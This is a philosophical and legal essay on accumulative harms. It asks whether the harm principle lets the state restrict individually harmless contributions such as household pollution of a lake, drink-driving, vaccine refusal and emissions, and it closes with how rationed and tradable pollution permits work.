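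Parfit would say that pouring in a pint is right because it belongs to a set of acts that together help the men. Nefsky asks why it belongs to that set if it makes no difference to their thirst. Christopher Kutz tries to answer this by saying that people take part in a collective act when they intend to do their part in a joint project. But drivers who damage the climate have no joint project. Nefsky adds that a torturer need not intend to take part in torture if she turns the dial only because someone pays her fifty dollars and she has worked out that the turn is harmless.

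Kutz sometimes allows that people can also take part by expressing support. Nefsky objects that a donor could then take part by wearing a T-shirt supporting the rescue while keeping her water. The explanation has to give her a reason to pour the water into the cart.

In earlier work, Cullity argued from fairness that if a group ought to relieve the men, it is unfair for some members to leave the work to the others. Nefsky imagines people pushing a car uphill, one of whom is so weak that his pushing doesn't move the car faster or make the others' work easier. It makes little sense to call his effort a fair share of the work. If the complaint against someone who doesn't contribute is only that he keeps something the others have given up, a donor in the desert could satisfy it by pouring her pint onto the sand.

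A proposal by Wieland and van Oeveren fits accumulative harms more closely. They say that someone takes part in a harm, whatever her intentions, if she and enough other people add to the quantity that causes it, such as greenhouse gas in the air. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, thinks this is plausible only because people already assume that the addition does something useful or harmful. She imagines two starving hikers near a vending machine that sells four-dollar granola bars and gives no change. If someone has already put in four dollars, a fifth adds to the money in the machine but buys the hikers nothing.

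Vance is more sympathetic to judging people by what their group does. He describes four people who push a car over a cliff with someone trapped inside, when three would be enough. They say truthfully that they only want some exercise. A passing jogger who joins in clearly acts wrongly, even though he makes no difference. Vance concludes that it is normally wrong to join in a severely harmful activity if one intends or foresees the harm and could refrain without much sacrifice.

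Sinnott-Armstrong gives the counterexample of an airport so noisy that passengers miss their flights. A traveller adds to the noise by saying loudly that she wishes everyone would be quiet, and Sinnott-Armstrong thinks she does nothing wrong. Vance replies that this depends on the stakes, and that speaking would be wrong if she knew the noise was about to make a courier with a donated kidney miss a flight.

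### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky thinks it is a mistake to assume that an act that makes no difference must be useless, so she does not conclude that people in the desert may keep their water. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, observes that people sometimes see their vote as real progress towards electing a candidate without expecting it to decide the election, and she thinks they are getting something right. On her view, roughly, a pint can help as long as the men might otherwise stay thirsty partly because too few people gave water.

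Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, develops a similar idea in terms of causes. He holds that an act can be one of many causes of an outcome without determining whether the outcome happens. If a harm may or may not occur, each contribution brings it closer or makes it more secure, so people have a reason not to contribute. On his view, each turn of the dial is a cause of the victim's pain.

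These accounts explain why a donor should put her water in the cart rather than on the sand. They are less clear about what the men gain from a single pint. If the pint has no chance of changing how any of them feels, a donor who cares only about the men may wonder why she should give it up. If it has such a chance, Kagan's account already gives her a reason.

### Whether a group can do harm that no member does

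Parfit imagines two people shooting him at the same time, when either shot alone would have killed him. He thinks they harm him together, although neither does so individually. He counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, because a larger group could include bystanders. If Fred Astaire is dancing nearby, Parfit would also have lived if all three had acted differently, but Astaire did not help to kill him.

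At the lake there was no single smallest group. Neil Feit handles such cases by combining all the groups that tie for smallest, as Jedenheim Edling explains in *A new principle of plural harm* (2021). In the example with 10,000 acts and a threshold at the 6,000th, 4,001 people would have to refrain to prevent the harm, and combining all the groups of that size includes everyone.

Jedenheim Edling defends the general idea of group harm on the ground that "there cannot be a harm without a harmer". *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* rejects it because, in the example, each gunman would have fired whatever the other did. If they had not both fired, one of them still would have, and the victim would have died anyway. People may find the idea attractive because they picture accomplices, who would both have stayed at home if either had. The paper allows that each gunman may still act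 wrongly and share responsibility for the death.

Spiekermann reports a further difficulty raised by Bart Gruzalski and Michael Otsuka. If there is a smallest group whose restraint would prevent a harm, restraint by one person fewer would not be enough, so one person's restraint can make a difference. Parfit's rule therefore needs the kind of sharp boundary that the Harmless Torturers case was meant to exclude. The rule works better when people have clearly passed the threshold for harm, as when all the households in the lake village discharge.

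### Which contributors the harm principle reaches

If imperceptible harms count, the harm principle covers everyone who contributes to a harm that grows a little with each contribution, provided that each tiny setback also violates someone's rights. Counting imperceptible harms brings no one else under the principle when the damage happens all at once at a threshold and the total is already far past it, because a further contribution doesn't set back anyone's interests even slightly.

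The appeal to expected harm has stranger results. When 10,000 people are certain to act and the threshold is known to lie at the 6,000th act, no single act has any expected harm, because the harm would happen without it. If 4,000 of them stop, each of the remaining 6,000 can prevent the entire harm by stopping too. Each contributor therefore has a better excuse when more people act than the harm requires. The expected harm also depends on what people know. Someone who has no idea where the threshold lies risks harming others, while a neighbour who knows it will be passed anyway does not. Most people who take this risk harm nobody, so the harm principle covers them only if it applies to dangerous acts as well as harmful ones.

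Nefsky's and Gunnemyr's accounts apply to people whose acts could help bring about a harm, while it is still uncertain whether the harm will happen. Once the harm is inevitable, these accounts no longer give anyone a reason based on that harm to refrain. Parfit's appeal to groups can apply to every contributor even then, and Vance's version applies to those who foresee the harm and could easily refrain. But these views hold only that a contributor does wrong or belongs to a group that does harm, not that her own act harms anyone.

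The premise that each contribution is harmless often fails when damage grows smoothly, and it is doubtful when the total may be close to a threshold. It is hardest to deny when so many people contribute that no one of them could prevent the harm. A defender of the harm principle who wants the law to restrict those people has to argue that it may restrict someone whose own act is harmless.

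## When the law may restrict people whose own acts are harmless

Whether the harm principle allows the law to restrict harmless acts depends on which version of the principle is meant. In *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, Duff and Marshall (2015) argue that writers since Mill have shifted between two versions. Under the Harmful Conduct Principle, there is good reason to criminalise a type of conduct if it wrongfully harms others or creates a danger of harm. Under the Harm Prevention Principle, there is good reason to criminalise it if doing so would efficiently prevent harm to others, even if the conduct itself is harmless.

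The puzzle about AI depends on a strict form of the Harmful Conduct Principle, under which the state may restrict an act only if that act harms someone. Feinberg's official definition is a version of the Harm Prevention Principle, though Duff and Marshall observe that he mostly discusses conduct that is harmful in itself.

Drink-driving shows how the Harmful Conduct Principle and the Harm Prevention Principle differ. In Britain a driver commits an offence if her blood alcohol is above a fixed limit. Many drivers over the limit are less safe, but a few drive as well as ever, and some of them may know it because they have taken tests. Such a driver harms nobody and takes no unreasonable risk, so the Harmful Conduct Principle gives no reason to stop her, but the Harm Prevention Principle does. A fixed limit probably deters dangerous driving better than a law that requires the police to prove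 each driver was impaired.

The two principles differ more on accumulative harms. The Harmful Conduct Principle covers all but the unusual drunk drivers. But if all 100 households discharge into the lake and the damage comes all at once, it covers none of them, because no single kilo affects whether the water is safe. The Harm Prevention Principle supports a limit on every household.

Duff and Marshall give the example of dumping rubbish in a river, which endangers health only if many people do it. They consider extending the Harmful Conduct Principle by saying that everyone has a civic responsibility not to contribute, even minimally, to a serious accumulative harm. But people would disagree about what that responsibility required, so a government would have good reason to write detailed rules. Those rules would forbid some dumping that added nothing to the danger, and the Harmful Conduct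 Principle could not justify punishing it.

### From a rule to a crime

The Harm Prevention Principle seems to allow too much, because a state might prevent a good deal of harm by punishing people who have done nothing wrong. Duff and Marshall accept that the criminal law may punish only wrongful conduct, and they justify criminal penalties in three steps.

1. The state has good reason to regulate a type of conduct if regulation would efficiently prevent harm. A regulation does not condemn anyone, so the conduct need not have been wrong beforehand.
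2. If the regulation suits its purpose and its burdens are reasonable, citizens have a civic duty to obey it. This includes people who could safely ignore it.
3. Anyone who breaks it therefore wrongs her fellow citizens, which is a good reason, though not a conclusive one, to make the breach a crime.

An official who followed this reasoning would tell a household that the village needs a rule to keep the total down, and that the household has a duty to follow it. He would not claim that the household's own kilo was poisoning the village.

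This also avoids the circularity in Feinberg's account of pollution, in which nothing was wrongful until the rule existed. Duff and Marshall think the state may protect people from all sorts of harm, including accidents and natural events. The illness alone can justify the village's limit, and the wrong comes later, when somebody breaks it.

Duff and Marshall's argument depends heavily on the second step, which anyone who thinks citizens have no duty to obey even well-made rules can reject. The argument also relies mainly on the condition that burdens be reasonable to protect liberty, but gives no measure of when a burden is too great. Giving up a second glass of wine before driving is a small sacrifice, but a rule that closed somebody's business would be much harder to call reasonable.

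Someone might also accept the regulation but object to the criminal penalty. Germany treats many minor breaches as *Ordnungswidrigkeiten*, administrative offences that carry penalties without the full condemnation of a criminal conviction. Duff and Marshall reply that there is still a good reason to criminalise such breaches, though other reasons sometimes outweigh it. For the lake, a modest administrative fine might well be enough, and fining a harmless household is easier to justify than convicting it of a crime.

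Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, sketches a reason someone might still insist that the law restrict only harmful conduct. On this view, the state may coerce a person only if her disobedience would give somebody else a grievance, and nobody has a grievance unless her conduct harms or endangers them. At the lake, though, a household that kept to its limit would surely have a grievance against a neighbour who ignored his, even if his extra kilo made nobody ill. It could complain that he had benefited from everyone else's restraint while showing none himself.

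Edwards also describes an argument that starts from the damage the criminal law does. Prison can ruin careers and families, a mere accusation can harm someone's prospects, and cautious people may give up lawful activities that resemble forbidden ones. This damage is a good reason to demand that every criminal law prevent harm, but it does not seem to be a reason to demand that each forbidden act be harmful.

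### Which principle Mill held

Scholars have found both principles in Mill. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, contrasts a harm-causation reading, defended by D. G. Brown and more recently Mark Tunick, with David Lyons's reading, on which society may interfere with any conduct if doing so prevents harm to others. Brown and Tunick can point to Mill's statement that interference is out of the question when someone's conduct affects only himself. Lyons's reading fits Mill's view that society may compel people to testify in court or perform easy rescues, even though a bystander who fails to rescue a drowning man did not cause him to drown.

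Tunick's case rests partly on evidence Mill gave to a Royal Commission in 1870. The Contagious Diseases Acts restricted prostitutes to limit the spread of disease, and Mill objected that the law targeted the women and not the men who infected their wives. Tunick infers that Mill would allow interference only with the proximate cause of a harm. Saunders replies that Mill did not rule out examining the women, as long as the men were examined too. Mill also wanted to punish policemen drunk on duty and to pursue people who received stolen goods, although somebody else commits the theft in both cases.

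Saunders concludes that Mill did not limit interference to proximate causes, but he leaves open whether the person interfered with must play some part in causing the harm. The answer would not matter much in the lake case, because each household's waste is in the water that makes people ill. Even a fairly strict causal requirement might cover all 100 households, provided that someone can be part of a cause without making a difference to the outcome.

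Another passage that Saunders quotes may be more useful. Mill says that people owe it to society not to injure certain interests of others, and to each bear a share of the "labours and sacrifices" needed to protect society and its members from injury. Keeping to a limit on waste could count as such a sacrifice, and nobody would have to show that the household was doing harm.

Mill comes closer still to accumulative harm in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he says people sometimes ought to refrain from an act, even though it might do good in the particular case, because it is "of a class which, if practised generally, would be generally injurious". This reasoning seems to make a household's discharge wrong whatever its own effects.

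However, the remark is about what people morally ought to do, and Mill did not think the law should enforce every moral duty. The remark may also be too broad. If only one household lived by the lake, its kilo would still belong to a class of acts that would be injurious if 100 households performed them, but it would be absurd to forbid it. Mill qualified the idea in an 1872 letter to the logician John Venn. He agreed that an act should be judged by its own consequences, and said that asking what would happen if everyone did the same is mostly a way of discovering them. On that view, a household that already knows its kilo has no bad consequences has little reason to ask. Mill's text therefore gives some support to both principles but is not enough to choose between them.

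### Fair imputation

In *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch accept that the state may criminalise some acts that lead to harm only indirectly, but they think it must first show that it can fairly impute the harm to the person it punishes. Ferzan (2013) explains and criticises their view in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*.

In a familiar balancing test, a legislature weighs how bad and how likely the harm is against the value of the conduct and the loss of liberty, and it checks that a ban would not infringe rights such as privacy or free expression. Simester and von Hirsch object that this treats liberty as just one more factor to weigh. People have a right to be treated as separate individuals responsible for their own actions, so if a harm depends on what others choose to do, preventing it is not enough to justify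 a ban.

In such cases they look for "normative involvement" in the other person's choice. Someone who urges a crime or advises on how to commit it is involved in this sense. So is someone who supplies a military flamethrower, because its core function is to do harm. Someone who sells a car is not, and neither is someone whose harmless conduct others might imitate.

Households at the lake are not involved with one another in this way, since a family that empties its tank does not thereby endorse what its neighbours do. But von Hirsch says in *Harm and Wrongdoing in Criminalisation Theory* that normative involvement is not the only ground for imputing a harm. He and Simester give other reasons why an expert driver must obey a speed limit she could safely exceed. They say that no legislature can write a rule that catches only dangerous drivers, and that drivers often overestimate their own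 skill. They also argue that opting out is selfish because all drivers benefit from the limit, and that speeding is more dangerous because other people rely on everyone's obeying it. The appeal to shared benefit fits the lake best, because every household drinks water that is safe only if enough others do not pollute it.

Ferzan disagrees. She asks why Mario Andretti, the racing driver, must drive at 55 miles an hour. She argues that the difficulty of writing a better rule does not justify punishing someone to whom its purpose plainly doesn't apply. Similarly, the state could convict more guilty people by accepting weaker evidence, but that would not excuse punishing the innocent. Calling the driver selfish assumes that the rule should bind him, which is the point in dispute. If his speeding does endanger people who rely on the limit, the state should punish him for that danger and in proportion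 to it.

She also doubts that people are responsible for others' choices only when they are normatively involved in them. Using an example from the legal theorist Michael Moore, she says a farmer has no right to stack flax too close to a railway when he knows its engines throw sparks. She thinks the question should be whether someone imposes an unjustifiable risk, but admits that this moves the problem without solving it.

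Ferzan is not discussing accumulative harms, and her test gives an odd result when applied to them. If the other 99 households are certain to discharge their waste, the expected harm of one more kilo is zero, so no household imposes an unjustifiable risk of illness. She also suggests another kind of risk, that one person's disobedience will undermine a rule for everyone else. In her view, a man who runs a red light at noon with nobody in sight does no wrong, but someone who drives at 100 miles an hour among other cars weakens the speed limit even if he is perfectly safe. A household that openly ignored a limit on waste might weaken that limit in the same way. But this risk gives the state no reason to create a limit, because a limit can't be undermined before it exists.

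Duff and Marshall can partly answer this by describing the offence accurately. They would convict the expert driver of breaking a regulation she had a duty to obey, but would not let her sentence imply that she had endangered anyone. Similarly, a court could fine a household for exceeding its limit without holding it responsible for the village's illness. Fair imputation is harder to satisfy if the charge is poisoning the lake, which is a good reason not to bring that charge.

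### Whether pollution violates anyone's rights

Feinberg's definition of harm requires a violated right, which is a problem if Kernohan is correct that rights cannot justify protection from public, accumulative harms. Kernohan's argument is roughly as follows, with details filled in from the theories he names.

1. If a villager has a right to clean water, other people must owe her a duty to protect it.
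2. On H. L. A. Hart's will theory, having a right means having control over someone else's duty, including the power to waive it or insist on it. But nobody can waive or enforce a duty to keep the lake clean for herself alone, because everyone drinks the same water.
3. On the interest theories of David Lyons and Joseph Raz, a right depends on a duty that serves the right-holder's interests. But if the harm is accumulative, one household's restraint may do nothing for her interests, so they give no reason to put that household under a duty.
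4. Therefore none of these theories gives her a right against any particular polluter.

Kernohan concludes that regulation should aim to prevent harm to people's interests and should not try to protect their rights.

The third step is the weakest because it covers only the duties that each household owes separately. A villager's interest in not falling ill might justify a duty that all 100 households owe together, to keep the total below 60 kg. The defender of rights must then explain how a group that never agreed to anything can have a duty, and what one member owes if the others ignore it.

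Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, builds a different reply on Hart's own work. He argues that people have a moral right against pollution, which combines a right that others not impose risks on them negligently, recklessly or intentionally with a liberty to act in ways that impose no such risks. Other considerations can override the right. If a neighbour's pesticide spraying imposes an unjustified risk on a man, it violates his right, but Lercher thinks that the man's free agreement can make the spraying permissible.

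This works well for two neighbours, but if each of the 100 households needed the consent of the other 99, the village would need 9,900 consents, and one stubborn family could block everybody. Lercher's right also protects people from risk, so it has the same limit as Ferzan's test. It gives a villager a complaint against a household that might push the lake past its threshold, but not against one whose waste could no longer make any difference.

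Perhaps someone can violate a right without doing any harm. Bowen's *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging* examines cases in which a person seems to violate someone else's right against harm without making that person worse off. Bowen considers these cases a serious problem for most theories of rights, especially interest theories, which hold that rights necessarily protect people's wellbeing. If contributing to pollution is such a case, each contributor may wrong the villagers. But no single discharge would be a harm in Feinberg's sense, because it still sets back nobody's interests.

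If Kernohan's argument succeeds, the illness at the lake is not a harm in Feinberg's sense, however sick people become, and Feinberg's harm principle gives no reason to prevent it. This is awkward for Feinberg because he developed his account of accumulative harm for this kind of case.

The best way to fix Feinberg's definition of harm is probably to separate its two parts. Simester and von Hirsch define harm as damage to the means and resources that people need for a good life, and they treat wrongdoing as a further requirement for a criminal law. The village could then justify the rule by citing the damage to people's health, and justify punishing somebody by citing their breach of the rule. Feinberg would have to give up his definition, but he could still conclude that the state may limit the waste.

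Mill may not have had this difficulty if, as Saunders thinks, he never required a harm to violate a right. On this reading, a merchant does harm the rivals he drives out of business, but society is better off leaving him alone. The drawback of this wider definition is that it counts many ordinary losses as harms, so the state needs some other reason not to interfere with most of them.

### Clean hands

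The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks that even libertarians should accept coercion against harmless contributors in the case of vaccination. Libertarians hold that the state may use force only to protect people's rights, and not to promote the general welfare. In *A libertarian case for mandatory vaccination* (2016), Brennan appeals to the "clean hands principle", which prohibits people from taking part in the collective imposition of unjust harm or risk, and which he thinks the state may sometimes enforce. Someone who refuses a vaccine adds to a risk that unvaccinated people together impose on others, and Brennan says that the state may stop her for that reason, without any appeal to costs and benefits.

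In his main example, a firing squad of ten sharpshooters is about to shoot a child. They will all fire at once, and any one of the bullets would kill. Someone invites an eleventh person to join in. Her shot would make no difference, but firing would clearly be wrong, and stopping her by force would be permissible. BMJ's *Getting libertarians on board with mandatory vaccination* (2018) agrees about the eleventh shooter, but argues that the case is too unlike refusing a vaccine to persuade libertarians.

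One important difference is that each sharpshooter fires a bullet that is enough to kill, as BMJ notes, whereas an unvaccinated person may never infect anyone and hasn't aimed anything at anybody. The squad therefore resembles the two poisoners, not the households at the lake. A libertarian can condemn the eleventh shooter for firing a deadly shot at a child without any principle about groups.

*Libertarianism and Collective Action* (2018) likewise finds Brennan's cases too unlike refusing a vaccine. Another difficulty is that the risk depends on how many people refuse. Measles, for example, stops spreading when roughly 95 per cent of people are immune. If the vaccine always worked, a town of 10,000 could have about 500 unvaccinated people without serious risk of an outbreak. It is hard to say that 50 unvaccinated people together impose an unjust risk on anyone, but the case for compulsion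 is much better when there are 490. This resembles Feinberg's garrison threshold and has the same drawback, which is that people who refused early go free while latecomers must comply.

The principle also needs an account of which collective harms are unjust. Jubb's *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility* describes a neighbourhood where people start buying groceries at a new supermarket and the old shops go bankrupt. The shoppers have together ruined the shopkeepers, but few people would say that any of the shoppers had done wrong. Jubb thinks that everyone in the society should pay for a safety net, not just those who switched shops.

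He does think that contributors should sometimes pay for the harm they do together, on three conditions. They must have been able to avoid contributing without much burden to themselves, the payment must not ruin them financially, and the prospect of paying must not deter people from valuable activities. Although these conditions are meant for sharing out costs rather than for banning anything, they would be sensible limits on the clean hands principle too. Vaccination usually meets the first condition, because getting a vaccine is a small burden for most people.

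Brennan's argument shows that someone may act wrongly by joining a group that does serious harm, which makes it easier to justify coercion near a threshold. Even with such limits, it does not show that the state may restrict every harmless contributor. The argument is less helpful when the group's activity is as useful as driving or trade and the members would have to give up a great deal to stop.

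### Holding back and organising

A person might accept that she ought not to contribute to accumulative harms and still wonder how she could avoid it. Lichtenberg, in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, observes that duties not to harm people used to seem easy to fulfil, since most people can get through the day without killing or robbing anyone. But heating a house or buying a shirt may now contribute to harm on the other side of the world, and someone who tried to avoid every such contribution would have little time for anything else.

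Lichtenberg thinks it is a mistake to infer that these duties are weak, although she allows that what people can reasonably be expected to do depends partly on how much they would have to sacrifice. She suggests that each person might do a fair share. An American, for example, might cut her emissions to a level that would be sustainable if everyone in the country did the same.

At the lake, a fair share would be 0.6 kg per household. If all 100 households kept to it, the total would be exactly 60 kg. If only half did, the total would be 80 kg. If the damage came all at once, the village would then be just as ill as before, and the sacrifice made by the fifty households that kept to their share would have helped nobody.

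Lichtenberg therefore puts much of her hope in collective action, which also makes restraint easier, because a law can replace thousands of difficult private decisions with a habit. When San Francisco banned plastic bags in supermarkets and chain pharmacies, shoppers no longer had to work out which bags did the least damage, or find the willpower to refuse one while everyone else took theirs.

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, distinguishes two duties. People should hold back from contributing when serious harm is close and their restraint could help prevent it. Over the longer term, they should work together to create or reform institutions that prevent the harm reliably and fairly.

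She first rejects a duty never to do anything that sometimes adds up to harm when many people do it. Such a rule would forbid any well-off person to move into a working-class neighbourhood, since many such moves can price out the people who live there. It would also forbid one person to walk through a wilderness that thousands of walkers would destroy. She argues that people could reasonably reject the rule if a less restrictive one would prevent the harm about as well, which is much the same objection Feinberg makes to blanket prohibition.

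A narrower duty might fall only on the smallest group that could prevent the harm, as Parfit's appeal to groups suggests. Kahn tests this with a case in which twenty people release chemical A into another lake, thirty release B and forty release C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any mixture of all three produces a gas that kills six people. The duty would then fall on the twenty who release A. Kahn objects that it is unfair to put the whole burden on them, and that the plan would fail if even one of them refused to stop.

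She prefers to ask everyone to hold back, following Nefsky's view that people have reason to do so while the outcome is still open. Suppose each person asked has a 95 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others. If only the twenty are asked, the chance that all of them comply is about 36 per cent, so the six people have about a 64 per cent chance of dying. If all ninety are asked, the gas forms only when at least one person in each group refuses, and the six people's chance of dying falls to about 44 per cent, which is still dangerous.

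For this reason Kahn thinks people's main duty is to organise. A government can divide the burden in complicated ways and make exceptions, for instance by letting disabled people drive in a city centre where others may not. It can also settle which of several possible rules everyone should follow, and people are more willing to comply if they expect others to. Kahn recognises that governments often fail and no government has authority over the whole climate. This is partly why she gives the duty to individuals, who may have to reform existing institutions or build new ones.

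The duty to organise has the further advantage that it still applies when so many people contribute that restraint can't help. Nefsky's reason for holding back then disappears, but people can still campaign for a rule that would bring the total down. This duty faces a milder version of the same difficulty, because one more signature on a petition also rarely makes a difference. Kahn answers that people must take steps in response to what others do, but need not succeed on their own.

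Both philosophers discuss moral duties, and neither argues that the harm principle allows the state to enforce them. But if people ought to set up a fair scheme, it is easier to see why they should obey it once it exists, which supports the most doubtful step in Duff and Marshall's argument. Feinberg's proposal for such a scheme is a system of rationed permits.

### What two courts have decided

Courts have sometimes had to rule on small contributions to a large effect. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the United States Supreme Court upheld a penalty against Roscoe Filburn, a farmer in Ohio. The federal government had limited wheat production to keep prices up and given each farm an allotment. Filburn's was 11.1 acres. He sowed 23, harvested 239 bushels from the excess, and owed a penalty of 49 cents a bushel, or about $117.

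Filburn intended to use much of the wheat on his own farm, and he objected that Congress had no authority over it. The Court replied that a farmer who grows his own wheat does not need to buy any. Filburn's effect on the market might be trivial by itself, but together with that of many other farmers it was "far from trivial".

In Filburn's case the Court was deciding how far federal power extends, so its reasoning is a less direct answer than it seems to people who say that their own contribution makes no difference. The American constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and the question was whether wheat grown for use at home affected that commerce enough. The Court did not have to decide whether Filburn had harmed anyone, and in Feinberg's sense he had not, since other farmers have no right to a high price. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995) the Court refused to add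 up the effects of carrying guns near schools, because that was not an economic activity. If courts could add up the effects of every kind of act, Congress could regulate almost anything.

Climate change is a closer parallel. In an advisory opinion delivered in July 2025, the International Court of Justice found that states have a duty to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. It rejected some states' argument that the ordinary rules of responsibility could not be applied to a harm to which every country contributes. The Court said that many states and private actors can together create a risk of significant harm even when it is difficult to identify any one state's share, and that scientists can in any case estimate each state's total emissions.

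The Court held that a state acts wrongfully if it breaches its obligations, for example by failing to regulate the companies under its control. It did not hold that emitting greenhouse gases is wrongful in itself. This is similar to Duff and Marshall's view that the wrong lies in breaking a justified rule, whatever difference the individual breach makes. An injured state can hold each wrongdoing state responsible separately, but to obtain reparation it must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and its own injury.

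The opinion is not binding, and it concerns states, some of which emit enough to do noticeable damage alone. It describes a government's duty to take reasonable steps to control the combined emissions of millions of drivers, but it does not make any one of them a wrongdoer for driving to work.

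## How rationed permits work and what they require

Feinberg's remedy for an accumulative harm is to allow the activity but limit its total amount. He asks for "practical rules of institutional regulation" that avoid both blanket permission and blanket prohibition. For pollution, he had in mind an agency that allocates permits.

Banning every contribution to an accumulative harm would give up too much. Rowell (2012), in *Allocating Pollution*, uses the example of carbon monoxide, which kills hundreds of Americans a year. The air in most American homes contains between 0.5 and 5 parts per million, while the lowest dose known to do measurable harm is about 35. A rule against releasing any carbon monoxide would outlaw gas cookers and, strictly speaking, breathing out, since the human body also makes the gas. Feinberg's harm principle already counts against such a rule, since a less restrictive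 one, keeping the air below the harmful dose, would prevent the same poisonings and let people keep their cookers. Meylan-Stevenson (2025), in *Liberty, Harm, and Health*, treats this weighing as a second stage in justifying rules on air pollution. After showing that the harm principle permits it to interfere, the state must show that the benefits justify the burdens.

Free permission fails because each person bears so little of the harm she does. Suppose the 100 households at the lake each discharge a kilo of waste a week, and the safe total is 60 kg. A household can have its waste carted away instead, which costs $122 a week for the house nearest the road, $124 for the next, and so on up to $320 for the most remote. Each kilo discharged causes 50 hours of illness across the village, and people would pay $4 to avoid an hour of it. A household that stops discharging therefore spares the village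 $200 worth of illness a week, but only $2 of that is its own. No household will spend $122 or more to gain $2, so they all go on discharging. If the damage comes all at once, a household that stops by itself doesn't gain the $2 either.

Feinberg's discussion of compulsory state pensions suggests that a limit would not be paternalistic, even though the households drink the water themselves. He thinks that most people want the security such a scheme provides and could not get it as cheaply unless everybody took part. The few who would rather not join have to do so for the sake of the others. Likewise, a family that would happily take its chances with dirty water has to accept the limit for the sake of the other households.

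### Why exceeding a share is wrong

Until the village has shared out the safe total, it is hard to say which of the hundred kilos are excessive. Afterwards, a household that discharges without a permit uses part of the total allotted to others. Either the village exceeds the limit, or another household has to use less than its share to prevent this. The neighbours can therefore complain even if the extra kilo makes nobody ill.

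This complaint depends on the permits being shared out fairly. If the mayor had given every permit to his cousins, a household that ignored the scheme might be reckless, but it would hardly be unfair to the cousins. Kernohan, in a passage Lin quotes, says that the harm principle allows the state to impose duties to prevent harm, but that justice and efficiency must determine which duties.

Pearce (2021), in *Should contributions to climate change be criminalised?*, applies a similar test to greenhouse gases. He argues that the state may criminalise conduct that is not harmful, but that the conduct must be morally wrong. He thinks contributions to climate change can be morally wrong under certain conditions, though punishment would be proportionate for only some of the offences he considers.

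### Setting the total

American water law has a formula for setting the total. When a lake or river fails to meet its quality standard, the Clean Water Act requires the state to calculate a "total maximum daily load", which is the most of a pollutant that the water can receive and still meet the standard. The state then divides it up:

total maximum daily load = allocations to point sources + allocations to diffuse sources + margin of safety

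A point source is an identifiable outlet, such as a factory pipe. Diffuse sources include rain that washes fertiliser off fields, and their allocation also covers pollutants that enter the water naturally. The margin of safety allows for uncertainty about how much pollution the water can take.

The village can do the same calculation for each week. A safe load of 60 kg, minus a margin of 10 kg, leaves 50 kg for the households' pipes, so the village can issue 50 permits of 1 kg each. If rain also washed 8 kg a week off the surrounding fields, the village could issue only 42 permits, because 42 + 8 + 10 = 60.

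The margin matters most when the village is unsure of the safe load. If the safe load could be anything from 41 to 80 kg, as before, lowering the limit from 60 kg to 50 kg cuts the chance of spoiling the water from 19 in 40 to 9 in 40.

The formula is weakest on diffuse sources. Cooter and Porat (2005), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, note that the federal environmental agency has no formal authority to regulate them under the Clean Water Act, although they were the main reason about 40 per cent of surveyed American waters were not clean enough for uses such as fishing or swimming. The village can allow 8 kg for the fields, but if the fields release 20 kg, the total with 42 permits is 62 kg and the margin is gone.

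Much American environmental law limits pollution without capping the total. Driesen (2005), in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection*, defends the "feasibility principle", under which regulators set the strictest limits that will not cause widespread plant closures. He argues that pollution severely harms people at random, and that small costs to everyone else normally don't justify leaving those people unprotected. Closures are different because they also concentrate serious losses on particular people. Like rationed permits, the feasibility principle is a middle course between permission and prohibition, but its limits depend on what polluters can manage, which may not reduce pollution enough. If each household could feasibly cut its waste by only a quarter, the lake would still receive 75 kg a week.

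### Who gets the permits

A lottery would give each of the 100 households an equal chance at one of the 50 permits, and the village could hold a new draw every year. But a permit might go to the household beside the road, which could have its waste carted away for $122, while the most remote household would have to pay $320.

The village could avoid this by giving permits to the households that need them most, if officials could tell which those were. But every household would have a reason to exaggerate its need, and someone would have to decide whether a large family needed a permit more than a dairy.

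Governments often allocate permits by past use, partly because existing users would otherwise fight the scheme. This rewards whoever has polluted most and, if people expect it, gives them a reason to pollute more before their past use is counted. In the village, all the households have discharged the same amount each week, so this rule could only favour those who had lived there longest. Latecomers would then have the same complaint as those who reach Feinberg's garrison threshold after others have used up the slack.

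Finally, the village could sell the permits. The price would settle at about $220 a week, since fifty households would have to pay more than that for carting. A poor family in a remote house might be unable to afford a permit that a richer neighbour hardly needed. The village could reduce this unfairness by returning the money. Fifty permits at $220 raise $11,000, or $110 for each household. A buyer would then pay a net $110, and a household without a permit would have $110 towards its carting bill.

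Trading can lower the total cost of meeting a limit while keeping the initial allocation of permits fair. As McGee and Block explain, a firm that cannot reach its target can buy a permit from one that has exceeded its own, which gives firms a reason to cut pollution below the required level. Suppose the village allocates permits by lottery. If the winners may not sell, the losers will pay an average of $221 each for carting, or $11,050 in all. If the winners may sell, the permits end up with the fifty most remote houses, and the other fifty spend only $8,550 in all, while the lake still receives 50 kg.

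When people can trade permits, those who receive them need not be the ones who pollute. In *Just Emissions*, Caney therefore distinguishes the fair distribution of permits to emit greenhouse gases from the fair distribution of the emissions themselves. A household that wins a permit and sells it has had its fair share, even though it emits nothing.

### Sulphur dioxide

The largest early test of tradable permits covered sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-burning power plants that causes acid rain. Multinational Monitor (1990) described the proposal, which aimed to cut American emissions by 10 million tons a year and would base most plants' allowances on how much fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987. Many environmentalists were unhappy with the proposal.

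Congress passed the scheme later that year. Each allowance covered one ton. The 110 dirtiest plants had to join in 1995, and nearly all sizeable fossil-fuel plants followed in 2000, under a yearly cap that eventually fell to 8.95 million tons. Owners could sell spare allowances or save them for later. Instruments in the chimneys measured emissions continuously. For each ton a plant emitted beyond its allowances, its owner had to pay $2,000, a figure that rose with inflation, and lost one allowance from the following year.

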